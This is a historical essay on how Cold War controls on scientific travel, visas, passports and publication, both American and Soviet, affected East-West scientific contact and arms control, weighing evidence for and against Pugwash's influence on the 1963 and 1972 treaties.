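The panel had already finished its deliberations when the San Diego meeting took place. The Academy had set it up in February 1982 under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, with money from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The National Academies chose members from government, industry and science. The panel held briefings, had a subpanel on intelligence, and wrote to companies for their views. It also commissioned an outside study, *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), on how Soviet weapons designers used science.

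The panel agreed with much of the government's case. It accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of American technology, that more scientific information flowed east than west, and that some exchange visitors had intelligence assignments and had strayed well outside their agreed subjects. But it reported a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of "very little" of the problem, though it gave no figure. It also doubted that the Soviet military could gain much from open science in the near term.

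Its recommendations followed from what it thought a visitor could learn. A lecture or a journal article conveys results, while months of work in a laboratory can teach somebody how to make something. The panel therefore recommended that the government leave university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to application.
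- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The National Academy of Sciences proposed two mild limits for the few projects that met all four conditions but did not need classification. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working on projects it funded, though not from the campus or the classroom. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts and request changes within 60 days, but the university would keep the right to publish. A conference talk on how to tell an earthquake from an explosion would almost certainly have been allowed, because it gave the Soviet military no quick advantage.

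The panel thought that secrecy also harmed American military strength. American weapons were better partly because American researchers could criticise and build on one another's work, and controls would slow that down. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", its term for staying ahead by doing better research, to security by secrecy.

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of such research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Federal agencies had to decide before awarding money whether the research needed protection, and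 if it did, they had to classify it. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone.

The directive also made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export controls, which had caused much of the trouble, rest on statutes, so the government could still use them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The directive did not deal with visas, which mattered more for contact between the blocs, because a Soviet physicist who could not enter the country gained little from an American colleague's right to publish.

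### What the figures can show

Everyone who produced these numbers had an interest in them. Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon wanted stricter controls, and a long list of Soviet successes helped their case. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons* reported that when the Pentagon released its 1985 paper, Richard Perle, a Pentagon official and leading advocate of export controls, said the Soviet effort was vastly greater than anyone had believed. The Soviet officials who supplied the original estimates had reason to exaggerate, because large savings made their departments look good. The Academy had an interest too, as a body of scientists judging whether science was to blame.

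The low academic share is more believable than most of the other figures. The Pentagon had a strong reason to stress leaks from universities, yet in its own paper it attributed only about 5 percent of the most important acquisitions to the open collectors. That fits the panel's "very little" quite well, though the panel had reported three years earlier.

Defenders of the limits can reasonably reply that the share may have been low because the limits worked. American officials were screening visitors and rejecting research proposals throughout those years, and the open collectors might have done much better if officials had admitted everybody. Testing this would require figures from a period of looser screening, and neither the CIA nor the Pentagon published any. However, the argument supports the case-by-case screening that already existed in the 1970s much better than it supports the withdrawal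 of 150 unclassified papers at short notice.

A count of documents and machines is also a poor measure of military gain. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a study of how Soviet industry used imported equipment, observed that engineers who examined a Western machine could see how it was designed but might still be unable to develop it further, because they had not gone through the design process themselves. Copying saved time on the current generation of equipment but taught Soviet engineers less about designing the next one. If so, the 3,500 satisfied requirements partly reflect Soviet dependence on Western designs.

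The largest gap in the CIA and Pentagon accounts is that neither counted what the United States gained from contact. The panel thought that openness gave Americans access to Soviet science in many key areas and useful insight into Soviet institutions. Wallerstein gives an example from 1958, when both countries declassified parts of their fusion research, a step generally credited with advancing the field significantly. The accounts also omit any help that scientific contact gave to arms control. An official relying only on these papers would see a drawback to every visit and no benefit, and would sensibly refuse most of them.

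The effect of such refusals on arms control depends on who was applying. The CIA's list of subjects that interested Soviet-bloc visitors included computers, semiconductors, microbiology, lasers and nuclear fusion, but not seismology or the theory of deterrence. Velikhov, who later advised Gorbachev, worked on fusion, and the Soviet scientists best placed to explain missile defence to their leaders had probably worked on radars or lasers. A rule barring everyone with military knowledge would have excluded the people whose advice on weapons counted most in Moscow.

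## The view that governments would have reached the same treaties anyway

Critics and defenders of the limits both thought that meetings between scientists had large effects. A sceptic can doubt this, at least for arms control, on the grounds that leaders sign an agreement when it suits their interests and refuse when it doesn't, whether or not physicists have met at a conference.

### Interests, satellites and money

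The best evidence for this view on the test ban is that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the hard part of the problem, on which scientists had spent years. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a test ban, and Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse notes that much of the discussion was about inspection, which mattered mainly for underground tests. The treaty left these tests out because, as the historian of science Kai-Henrik Barth wrote in Physics Today, the two governments had failed to agree in 1959 on how to detect small ones.

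Leaders also had their own reasons to stop testing in the open air. Fallout had alarmed the public in many countries. Scientists had helped to raise that alarm, but they could do so without meeting Soviet colleagues. Leaders did not need foreign physicists to tell them what hydrogen bombs would do, since they had already learned this from secret government studies, as Kraft and colleagues point out.

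Sceptics credit satellites for SALT. In the 1950s, checking a limit on missiles would have required foreign inspectors to count them on the ground, and the Soviet government would not let them in. American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in 1960. Missile silos take many months to dig and are hard to hide from satellites, so by the end of the 1960s each government could count the other's silos without permission. SALT I froze launchers but not warheads. The theory that governments limit whatever they can count explains this much better than a theory about the spread of ideas.

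Satellites let the two governments check a limit on missile defences, and sceptics point to money and domestic politics to explain why they wanted one. Missile defence was expensive and might not have worked, and by 1969 American senators were fighting over whether to pay for the Safeguard system. Since Congress might have cancelled it anyway, the president had good reason to trade it for a limit on Soviet defences. With a treaty, Soviet leaders could avoid a costly race against a richer opponent.

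This account is simple and doesn't depend on unrecorded private conversations. Its weakness is that it appeals to leaders' interests, and what leaders see as their interest depends on what they believe about a weapon. A Soviet leader who thought that missile defences saved lives would have seen no gain in banning them. Adler and Evangelista thought that scientists supplied such beliefs, so a sceptic needs to show that leaders got them elsewhere.

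### Influence when the president wanted it

American scientists tended to influence policy when the president already wanted what they offered. Rubinson found that in the late 1950s the American Pugwash participants affected policy only intermittently. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, who led the American group, promoted the conferences to Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who replied that he was not at all sure of their value. The group's influence peaked around the 1963 treaty, under Kennedy, who valued technical advice and wanted a test ban.

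White House support for Pugwash fell quickly under Lyndon Johnson. In September 1964 Jerome Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty cabled from a conference in Czechoslovakia to ask Johnson for a greeting like those Kennedy had sent in earlier years. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, refused, replying that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had advised Bundy that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year because some members of Congress disliked Pugwash. Johnson still signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Some contact continued in those years, however, through the Doty–Millionshchikov group, a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament that had grown out of Pugwash.

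Officials also used the conferences for their own purposes. The British Foreign Office learned in 1965 that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants but sent no official representative, which made awkward conclusions easier to disown. The physicist Alvin Weinberg advised the American group that year not to lose the department's interest. He thought Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that officials were discussing but had not yet adopted. If he was right, some of the ideas that scientists took to Moscow came from officials in Washington.

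Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the American government dealt with scientists who opposed its nuclear policy. The government questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments for ending the arms race, and it countered technical arguments by promoting scientists who made technical arguments for the other side. At times it tried to take over its critics' arguments. Rubinson writes that the dissenters consistently lost and concludes that the Cold War ended on terms unrelated to scientists and nuclear weapons. His book *Redefining Science* (2016) also finds that the government withstood their efforts, though a 2017 review in Choice Reviews Online adds that scientists whom officials had dismissed as unpatriotic found a new role in the grassroots movement of the 1980s.

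Whether the scientists suffered a "defeat" depends on what they were trying to achieve. Rubinson judges them by whether they achieved nuclear disarmament, and by that standard the 1963 treaty was a failure even if scientists helped bring it about. He writes in the Pugwash chapter that they played an active role in it. His research therefore supports the claim that politicians decided when to listen to scientists, but not the sceptics' stronger claim that listening to them made no difference.

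### Credit claimed afterwards

Much of the evidence that Pugwash influenced the treaties comes from people who took part in it or dealt with it. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, surveyed the research and found that Pugwash is hard for historians to study, because its meetings were private, its organisation was complicated and it has no archive of its own. The review nevertheless collects several claims of influence. Karnofsky (2019) summarised it in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had paid for the work. He thought the review made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics. His evidence for the treaties of 1963 and 1972 was that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash. He also cited Gorbachev, who told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial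 in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky acknowledged that a literature review is not a detailed case study.

A sceptic would discount most of this testimony. Wiesner wrote in 1987, 24 years after the test-ban treaty, that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He was well placed to judge what had helped him, but he was describing his own effort, not Kennedy's decision. Gorbachev was talking to a founder of Pugwash and may have been trying to be polite.

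Soviet scientists had a motive at the time to exaggerate their influence on their government. At the Pugwash conference in Kitzbühel, Austria, in September 1958, Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, read out a telegram from Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that his delegation had persuaded them to see it instead as evidence of how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. Fabian Lüscher, who tells the story in Kraft and Sachse, explains that the Soviet members had to persuade foreigners that they had influence in Moscow, and persuade Moscow that they were useful for propaganda. Ten days after the conference's final press event in Vienna, Khrushchev ended the pause in Soviet testing that he had announced in March.

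The thin records don't support the sceptic's view either. If nobody wrote down what two physicists said over dinner, historians cannot show whether the conversation mattered.

### Was supervised contact enough?

Someone can accept that contact helped and still think supervised contact was enough. On this view, Soviet participants were worth talking to because the state had approved them. The Soviet delegation at the 1960 Moscow conference included the director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and the chairman of the state committee on atomic energy, who could both expect a hearing from the leadership. The official delegations from communist countries led the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman to doubt in 1971 that Pugwash was consistently a non-governmental organisation, but their official status was an advantage for an American who wanted to reach Khrushchev.

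In September 1959 Leo Szilárd, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, wrote to Khrushchev and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper, in which he argued for a stable balance between two nuclear forces. He sent both through Topchiev, a loyal party member, who passed them on to Khrushchev and gave the party's Central Committee a summary. Topchiev disliked the paper because it conflicted with the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament, and he advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union. But the leadership now had an American argument about deterrence, and no Soviet scientist had needed freedom to travel for it to get there. A Soviet physicist who left the country without official backing might have spoken more freely in Vienna, but he would have had nobody in Moscow to report to.

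Supervision also made this access less valuable. Before the 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, the Soviet Academy instructed its delegates to demand a rapid end to all tests and to rebut Western objections about weak controls and underground explosions. The delegates therefore arrived with orders on how to answer the main technical question in the official talks, which was whether a control system could detect underground explosions. American negotiators would have gained more from a Soviet seismologist's honest opinion, even if he knew nobody in the Kremlin. Delegates may have been franker in private, but Lüscher found little evidence about their informal talks.

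The argument also does not justify American visa refusals. A Soviet scientist who applied to enter the United States normally had his own government's approval, so an American official who turned him away was blocking supervised contact, the kind that is valuable according to this argument.

### What a claim of influence has to show

If contact influenced a treaty, then without it, and with everything else unchanged, the governments would have signed later, signed something different or not signed at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1960s without the contact, and comparing years with and without contact can be badly misleading.

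Scientific meetings could appear to produce arms agreements even if they had no effect, because both are more likely when relations between the blocs are good. Suppose, with invented figures, that relations are good in half of all years. Governments reach an agreement in 40 percent of the good years and 5 percent of the bad ones, whether or not scientists meet. Scientists meet in 90 percent of the good years and 20 percent of the bad ones. Agreements would then be almost four times as common in years with meetings (34 percent) as in years without them (9 percent), although the meetings have no effect. Something similar may have happened in the 1950s. Kraft and colleagues consider the thaw after Stalin's death the most important of the political conditions that made Pugwash possible, and the same thaw made official negotiations easier.

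Three tests can help to separate influence from coincidence in a particular case:

1. Timing. The leader or government began to change position only after the contact.
2. Delivery. A document from the time shows that the leader received the idea.
3. Rival channels. Nobody else, including the government's own experts, had already brought the leader the same message.

Szilárd's paper was delivered, as Topchiev's surviving note to the Central Committee shows. But Khrushchev never answered the letter, and no one has traced a change of policy to it. Wiesner attended the second Pugwash conference in the spring of 1958 and on his return told Eisenhower and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. He argued that no amount of Soviet testing would reduce the value of American weapons, a conclusion he could have reached without attending the conference. The President's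 Science Advisory Committee, of which he was a member, was also encouraging Eisenhower to negotiate.

The influence of other channels, such as diplomacy, is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, but finding such a channel doesn't prove that the scientists were irrelevant. A leader who hears the same thing from his ambassador and from a physicist may believe it because the two agree.

The sceptic also has to specify what "anyway" means. The limits on contact did no harm to arms control if governments would have signed the same treaties on the same dates. But if they would only have signed similar treaties eventually, contact could still have mattered a great deal, since a year's delay in the 1963 treaty could have meant another year of fallout.

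### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, which the history of particular treaties can at least partly answer.

| Question | Limits damaged arms control | Limits were a justified defence | Limits hardly mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much contact did the limits block? | Enough to keep out a few people with access to leaders | Mostly visits that risked giving away technology | Little that governments wanted to take place |
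| Did contact change anyone's position? | Yes, sometimes at the very top | It made some Western scientists more sympathetic to Soviet aims | Rarely; leaders listened to advice that suited them |
| What did the West lose through contact? | Little of military value | Useful technology, and a platform for Soviet propaganda | Nothing that affected the treaties |
| Did secrecy inside governments matter more? | It added to the harm by keeping scientists from their own leaders | It was a separate matter from keeping secrets from foreigners | Probably, since officials made the decisions |

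The answer to the last question could make the others less important, because freer travel would do little for a scientist whose own government neither informed nor consulted him.

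## American visa denials, passport refusals and publication limits

The contact that American limits blocked is the easiest to measure, because the people American officials turned away were free to complain in print. They complained most loudly in 1952, and most of them were from Western Europe.

### What the McCarran laws required

Congress passed both McCarran laws over President Truman's veto. Under the Internal Security Act of 1950, officials had to keep out foreigners who had belonged to a communist party or to an organisation considered a communist front, even for a week's visit. A letter in Physics Today's *Visas for Visiting Scientists* pointed out that this covered a scientist who had joined such a group to oppose the communists in it. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, which took effect that December, kept the restrictions on short visits but exempted people who had left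 a subversive organisation and actively opposed it for at least five years. Anyone else under the ban needed a waiver from the Attorney General. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know About the World*, officials refused thousands of visas a year under this rule for decades, though most of the applicants eventually got a waiver.

Both laws also restricted Americans' travel abroad. The 1950 Act made it a crime for members of a communist organisation to apply for a passport once the organisation had registered with the government or was under a final order to do so. The Communist Party never registered, so the ban took effect only when the order against the party became final in 1961. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1964 as too broad. The 1952 Act made it illegal for Americans to leave the country without a passport during a national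 emergency, once the president had issued a proclamation. Truman issued one in January 1953, which allowed officials to keep Americans in the country by withholding their passports.

### Refusal by delay

Delay could defeat a visa application even if nobody rejected it. Applicants completed a sworn questionnaire listing their addresses, jobs and every organisation they had belonged to over the previous fifteen years. A consul then questioned them about their politics and usually sent the file to Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pauling Applies Again for Passport* (1952), the head of the State Department's Visa Division told Congress that the backlog had risen from 651 cases in mid-1950 to 9,187 at the end of 1951. Scientists who did get visas mostly waited between four months and more than a year. Conference organisers seldom sent invitations more than six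 months ahead, so a visa that took seven months usually came too late.

Consuls had good reason to be slow. The Time article *Science*, on the visa dispute, explained that a consul could not judge a foreign physicist's politics but knew that "a no is safer than a yes". He might lose his career if he admitted someone who turned out to have had a fleeting contact with communism 20 or 30 years earlier, but nobody punished him if a physicist missed a conference.

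In a letter printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Can Science Remain International* (1952), the French physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet wrote that American officials kept raising applicants' hopes that a visa would arrive shortly, which kept them from making other plans. Jean Lecomte was invited to a congress in Columbus, Ohio, in June 1951 and was to give a series of lectures, but he never got there. Many French physicists had stopped applying. Leprince-Ringuet had heard people call the United States the "iron curtain of the West", and thought "semi-permeable wall" might be more accurate for physicists.

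### The Weisskopf committee

The Federation of American Scientists, an organisation concerned with the effects of science on public affairs, set up a four-man committee on the problem in October 1951. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at MIT, presented its first report in Washington on 1 May 1952. Physics Today's *Science and Communication* printed much of it. The committee had collected cases that scientists reported, many in letters from abroad. It knew of about sixty visas that officials had refused or delayed indefinitely, and guessed that the true number was at least three times as large. It also estimated that at least half of all foreign scientists who wanted to enter the United States, and perhaps 70 percent of the French, met some difficulty.

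These estimates are rough because the committee's letters came mostly from people with a grievance. A scientist who got his visa in three weeks had little reason to write. Also, not everyone in the half who met "difficulty" was refused. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, testified in October 1952 that perhaps fewer than 3,000 scientists visited the United States each year, not counting students. Even if all 180 cases the committee guessed at had occurred in one year, they would have been only about 6 percent of applicants, assuming that nearly 3,000 others got in. Most of the half who met difficulty must therefore have arrived late or after an unpleasant interview. Waterman also thought there were not very many outright refusals. He blamed most of the damage on a few seemingly unjustified refusals of outstanding people, and on a process so hostile that others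 would not go through it.

The French figure arose because almost all members of the Association des Travailleurs Scientifiques who applied were refused visas. About 70 percent of French scientists were or had been members of this professional body, which included people of every political view. The committee suspected that officials had blacklisted the association because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a nuclear physicist and a communist, had been its president for a year after the war.

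Physicists fared worst, according to the committee, because non-scientists thought of their whole field as "atomic". A consul who could not tell cosmic-ray research from bomb research would be more careful with a physicist than with a botanist. But the Federation of American Scientists also found that some biologists and chemists with no connection to classified work had trouble, and it thought scientists as a group were treated worse than businessmen or athletes.

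### "America's Paper Curtain"

In October 1952 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists devoted a special issue to the visa laws. The sociologist Edward Shils opened it with an editorial, "America's Paper Curtain", and Albert Einstein and several other well-known scientists contributed statements. Much of the issue was case histories. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher living in Britain, had been an active anti-communist for 20 years. The University of Chicago gave him a permanent post, but he resigned it after waiting a year for an answer to his visa application. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had been important to the wartime bomb project, was refused a visa. The State Department was embarrassed enough to promise a study of the 26 cases in the issue, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Visas, Science, and the Campaign* (1952).

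The visa situation was already improving by then. Weisskopf had just returned from Europe, where he found that consuls answered sooner and asked fewer irrelevant questions about the distant past, though "in many cases the answer is still no". He later reported in the Bulletin that refusals had fallen further, but that applications had also fallen because many foreign scientists no longer wanted to come. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since it can fall either because officials are more lenient or because fewer scientists apply, and both seem to have happened.

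Conference organisers also moved meetings out of the United States. The American Psychological Association had planned to hold the 1954 International Congress of Psychology in New York, but held it in Montreal with its Canadian colleagues to spare some 600 foreign guests the visa process. In 1955 four more international science conferences left the United States, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The International Congress of Genetics, meeting in Italy, asked that its next congress avoid any country likely to refuse scientists entry over their politics or place of birth. Time noted that the resolution was aimed at the United States, not the Soviet Union.

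### The case for the laws

Supporters of the laws could cite a recent and serious case of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, had come to the United States during the war with the British team that worked on the atomic bomb. He passed the design to the Soviet Union and confessed in January 1950, eight months before Congress passed the first McCarran law. Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party as a young man, so asking visitors about old memberships had some justification. An invitation from a respectable laboratory also did not prove that a visitor was harmless.

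The scientists cited the same wartime project in reply. Uilman's *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists* reports that John Van Vleck, the retiring president of the American Physical Society, said in January 1953 that the United States would not have developed the atomic bomb or radar if the visa rules then in force had applied in 1942. Van Vleck and the supporters of the laws were both right, because the policy that let in the foreign physicists who helped build the bomb also let in Fuchs. A questionnaire would not have reliably separated them, since a spy could lie on it.

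The complaint is stronger for ordinary visits in the 1950s. Fuchs had clearance and spied from inside a secret laboratory, whereas most refused visitors wanted to attend open meetings or teach at universities. Waterman accepted that the government needed strict security and should screen out foreign agents. He proposed an easier procedure for visits of a few weeks or months than for immigration, and a test of present sympathies instead of any past affiliation. These changes would have kept the screening for spies while avoiding many of the cases that embarrassed the government.

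### Linus Pauling's passport

American scientists who wanted to go abroad needed passports from the State Department's Passport Division, which Ruth Shipley had run since 1928. She told Congress in early 1952 that the division had refused more than 200 passports under its policy on communists. It was also trying to bring home Americans abroad who, in its view, were working against the government.

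Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, applied for a passport in January 1952 to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins. He was to speak first, and the participants were going to debate his discovery, the alpha helix, a spiral shape that parts of many proteins take. Ruth Shipley, head of the State Department's Passport Division, answered in February that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*. When the Department refused him again, Pauling, who denied ever having been a communist, said he had been told that it suspected him of being one and that his anti-communist statements had not been strong enough. Months earlier, chemists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences had attacked his theory of chemical bonds as "pseudoscientific"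 and hostile to Marxism.

Pauling missed the meeting in May. Einstein and a senator from Oregon protested publicly, and on his fourth try Pauling got a passport for England and France that expired on 1 October. In 1954 the State Department stopped him from going to India, where Prime Minister Nehru had invited him to the opening of a research institute, and it refused him again on 1 October. It issued him a passport after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year.

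Refusing Pauling a passport protected no secret, because the shape of a protein was neither classified nor useful in a weapon. He had, however, spoken against the hydrogen bomb at Carnegie Hall in 1950. The State Department defended its policy on other grounds, arguing that communists were part of a conspiracy that international travel helped to advance. It said it could refuse anyone it had "reason to believe", from its files, was a party member or likely to act against American interests abroad. That argument was reasonable for couriers and party organisers, but it did not fit a chemist whose work Soviet chemists had just denounced.

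### *Kent v. Dulles*

The Supreme Court ended most of these refusals on 16 June 1958 with its 5–4 decision in *Kent v. Dulles*. The artist Rockwell Kent had wanted to visit England and attend a World Council of Peace meeting in Helsinki. The State Department refused him a passport on the ground that he was a communist, and would not consider his application further unless he swore an affidavit about party membership, which he declined to do. The majority held that the right to travel was part of the "liberty" that the Constitution protects, and that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to withhold passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. It did not decide whether Congress could grant that power, but said that such a law would raise grave constitutional questions.

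A companion case, *Dayton v. Dulles*, was closer to the concerns about espionage. Dayton, a physicist who had worked on federal projects, applied for a passport to take a research post in Bombay. The Secretary of State objected to his long friendship with Bernard Peters, a physicist already at the institute there, and relied partly on confidential files about Peters. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Dayton as well.

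*Kent* left in place bans on travel to particular countries, which courts continued to uphold because they applied to all citizens regardless of belief. By the early Cold War the State Department stamped every American passport invalid for travel behind the Iron Curtain. Such a ban affected East-West contact more directly than Pauling's case did, since he had wanted to go to London.

### Atomic data, and what came out at Geneva

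The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted data were secret from the start, whoever produced them, unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify. Lawyers later called them "born secret". The maximum penalty for disclosing them with intent to injure the United States was death.

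The law made public discussion of atomic policy difficult. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the wartime bomb project, said in 1952 that frank public discussion of the industrial uses of atomic energy was impossible. Secrecy could also impede American work on arms control. Atomic scientists complained after the war that the bomb project had told its specialists so little about one another's work that nobody could properly study whether inspection would be feasible. A reactor expert, for example, needed to know about chemical plants to say where a violator might divert plutonium.

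American law also barred sharing atomic secrets with allies, even the British, who had helped to build the bomb. Congress loosened the law in 1954, partly so that private companies could build reactors. In August 1955 scientists from more than 70 countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. For the meeting, the American government released designs of research and power reactors, methods of processing uranium ore and the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used fuel. It also released measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Weapon designs, the main methods of enriching uranium and most fusion research stayed secret.

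When the delegates compared their measurements, the Soviet and Western values agreed closely, so each side had been guarding numbers that the other already had. The release still carried some risk, as India later used the same extraction chemistry to obtain the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Secrecy about plutonium chemistry may have slowed countries with smaller programmes, but India's test does not show that it protected the United States from the Soviet Union, which had tested a plutonium bomb in 1949.

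### West Europeans and East-West arms control

The 1952 complaints mostly concerned French and British applicants, with some other Europeans and a few Mexicans. The Weisskopf committee gave no figure for applicants from the Soviet bloc. Its evidence therefore shows that the McCarran laws damaged Western science, but it provides little direct information about contact with Soviet physicists. Until after Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet state let so few of its scientists travel west that American consuls had hardly any to refuse.

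The meetings that mattered for arms control later in the decade also took place outside the United States. Soviet scientists needed no American visa for the 1955 meeting in Geneva, the first Pugwash conference in Canada in 1957 or the Conference of Experts, which opened in Geneva two weeks after the *Kent* ruling. Most American scientists could not afford to travel to meetings abroad, but the few who advised presidents could.

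Some indirect harm to arms control is plausible. West Europeans often acted as go-betweens, and the rules cast suspicion on those with Eastern origins or left-wing colleagues. A cautious consul would have worried about someone like Joseph Rotblat, who was born in Poland, worked in London and later ran Pugwash. The committee also warned that French scientists spoke of a "uranium curtain" and that Europeans were coming to see America and Russia as equally bad. That weakened Washington's position when it asked Moscow to open up, although Stalin probably would not have admitted inspectors even if Polanyi had been able to go to Chicago.

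The American rules of the early 1950s therefore probably blocked very little of the contact that could have led to a treaty. The same powers mattered more once Soviet scientists, who needed Moscow's permission to apply for visas, began to do so. In the 1980s, for example, the American government restricted papers at conferences and, in 1986, attached conditions to visas for Soviet seismologists.

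## How Soviet exit permissions and supervised delegations worked

A Soviet scientist needed official approval to accept a foreign invitation. In 1955 the Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the group that ran the country, ruled that the Central Committee had to consider every delegation entering or leaving the Soviet Union. Tikhonov (2026) describes the ruling in *The USSR Academy of Sciences and Soviet Scientific Diplomacy*, drawing on party archives, and adds that officials approved both the delegates and the purpose of each scientific trip.

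Academy staff made five times as many trips abroad in 1956 as in 1954, partly because Stalin's successors thought scientists made good ambassadors. Khrushchev told the British physicist John Cockcroft that scientists' language probably did more for mutual understanding than that of diplomats, who often thought one thing and said another.

### From the invitation to the airport

Suppose a Western university invited a physicist at one of the Academy's institutes to a conference in 1960. He first needed the support of his institute's commission on foreign contacts, which the Academy had made compulsory in 1959. The director or a deputy ran the commission, and its other members were three to five leading scientists, the institute's secretary, and one representative each from the party and the trade union. If the commission backed him, the institute wrote a character reference that also listed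 his earlier trips abroad. The Academy's foreign department handled the arrangements, and the Academy sent the Central Committee's science department a letter and a justification for the trip.

The district party committee also examined him. A scientist interviewed by Centropa, an oral-history project, remembered a commission there that studied people's biographies and asked "idiotic questions". The KGB vetted him next. According to JDoc's *How Did People Leave the Soviet Union to Go Abroad?* (2024), anyone going to a capitalist or developing country filled in many questionnaires, and the KGB then made its own checks and wrote an assessment of whether to let the person leave.

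The Central Committee's travel commission vetted each traveller. It counted 95,991 applications of all kinds in 1957, or more than 300 for each working day, so it must have relied heavily on the applicants' files. The party leadership then approved the delegation as a whole, usually through the Secretariat, although from 1954 to 1957 the Presidium more often did this.

Spending foreign currency also required high-level approval. When the International Mathematical Union raised its fees by half in 1963, the president of the Academy, Mstislav Keldysh, had to ask the Central Committee for about $260 more and then settle the matter with two ministries.

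Any of these offices could hold up an application. In 1964 the Academy asked the Central Committee to simplify the procedure because Soviet scientists were arriving late at international meetings or missing them. Delays at American consulates had much the same effect in 1952, but a Soviet scientist might have to wait for both Soviet exit permission and an American visa.

A powerful friend could shorten the process. The scientist in the Centropa interview lost his permission to travel. His former supervisor, who chaired the commission that allotted flats to Academy members, got it back for him by pressing the foreign department to settle the matter with the KGB. Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist and the son of Pyotr Kapitsa, told PBS that he met a vice-president of the Academy in about 1967, two days before leaving for Australia. The vice-president thought he should go to America instead and intervened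 to send him there.

### Clearing the paper

A speaker also needed permission for what he was going to say. According to émigré scientists, a commission at the author's institute read the manuscript and signed a certificate, the *akt ekspertizy*, stating that the manuscript contained no secrets or other information barred from publication. Soviet journals required this certificate with every submission, and the state censorship office made its own check before printing. Sending a manuscript abroad required further approval.

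Scholars had won some relief from secrecy checks even in Stalin's last years. According to *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, the academic councils of the humanities and social science institutes gained the right to decide which works needed checking. Most historians and philologists in the Academy could then publish. The concession did not help physicists, whose work had more to do with weapons.

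Reviewers had no clear law to apply. Tsypkin (1990), a Soviet émigré, noted in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* that the country still had no law on state secrets, so the term "military secret" remained very vague. He added that the General Staff's censors could punish newspapers for publishing one. A reviewer who approved a paper that later caused trouble could not cite a law in his defence, so he probably found it safer to refuse, as the American consuls did.

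### Under supervision abroad

Before departure, officials briefed the travellers, often more on behaviour than on science. Yuri Ivanov, a power-station engineer who visited England in October 1962, recalled that this surprised his group. The officials forbade them to meet émigrés or talk about politics. *Features of Scientific Tourism in the USSR* (Orlov, 2023), which cites Ivanov's memoir, also quotes the official rules of conduct from 1979. Travellers had to obey the head of the delegation strictly and needed their employer's consent to carry even unclassified work papers. With the head's permission, they could give foreigners information, but only what their business required.

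At a technical meeting on arms control, a Soviet specialist who knew of a measurement that would settle an argument was not supposed to mention it without the agreement of his delegation's head, who might be a loyal administrator who did not understand the physics.

In 1964 the Academy offered to give delegates specific propaganda assignments, such as speaking to the foreign press or promoting agreed positions at conferences. A 1943 decree had also required travelling scientists to help the intelligence services, though Tikhonov finds it hard to say how many Academy scientists did.

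The head of the delegation was also supposed to bring everyone home. The mathematician Viktor Maslov recalled that before his first trip to Greece, in the 1960s, a senior official of Moscow University persistently asked him whether he might stay abroad. At the Acropolis, the leader of his group became suspicious whenever Maslov lingered over the sculptures.

After the trip, each scientist had to submit a detailed report on all his contacts with foreign colleagues, but many never did. The State Committee for Cultural Relations, which supervised the briefings, complained to the Central Committee about missing reports and about scientists who sat through meetings without defending Soviet positions. It criticised Academy staff most often, perhaps because they travelled most.

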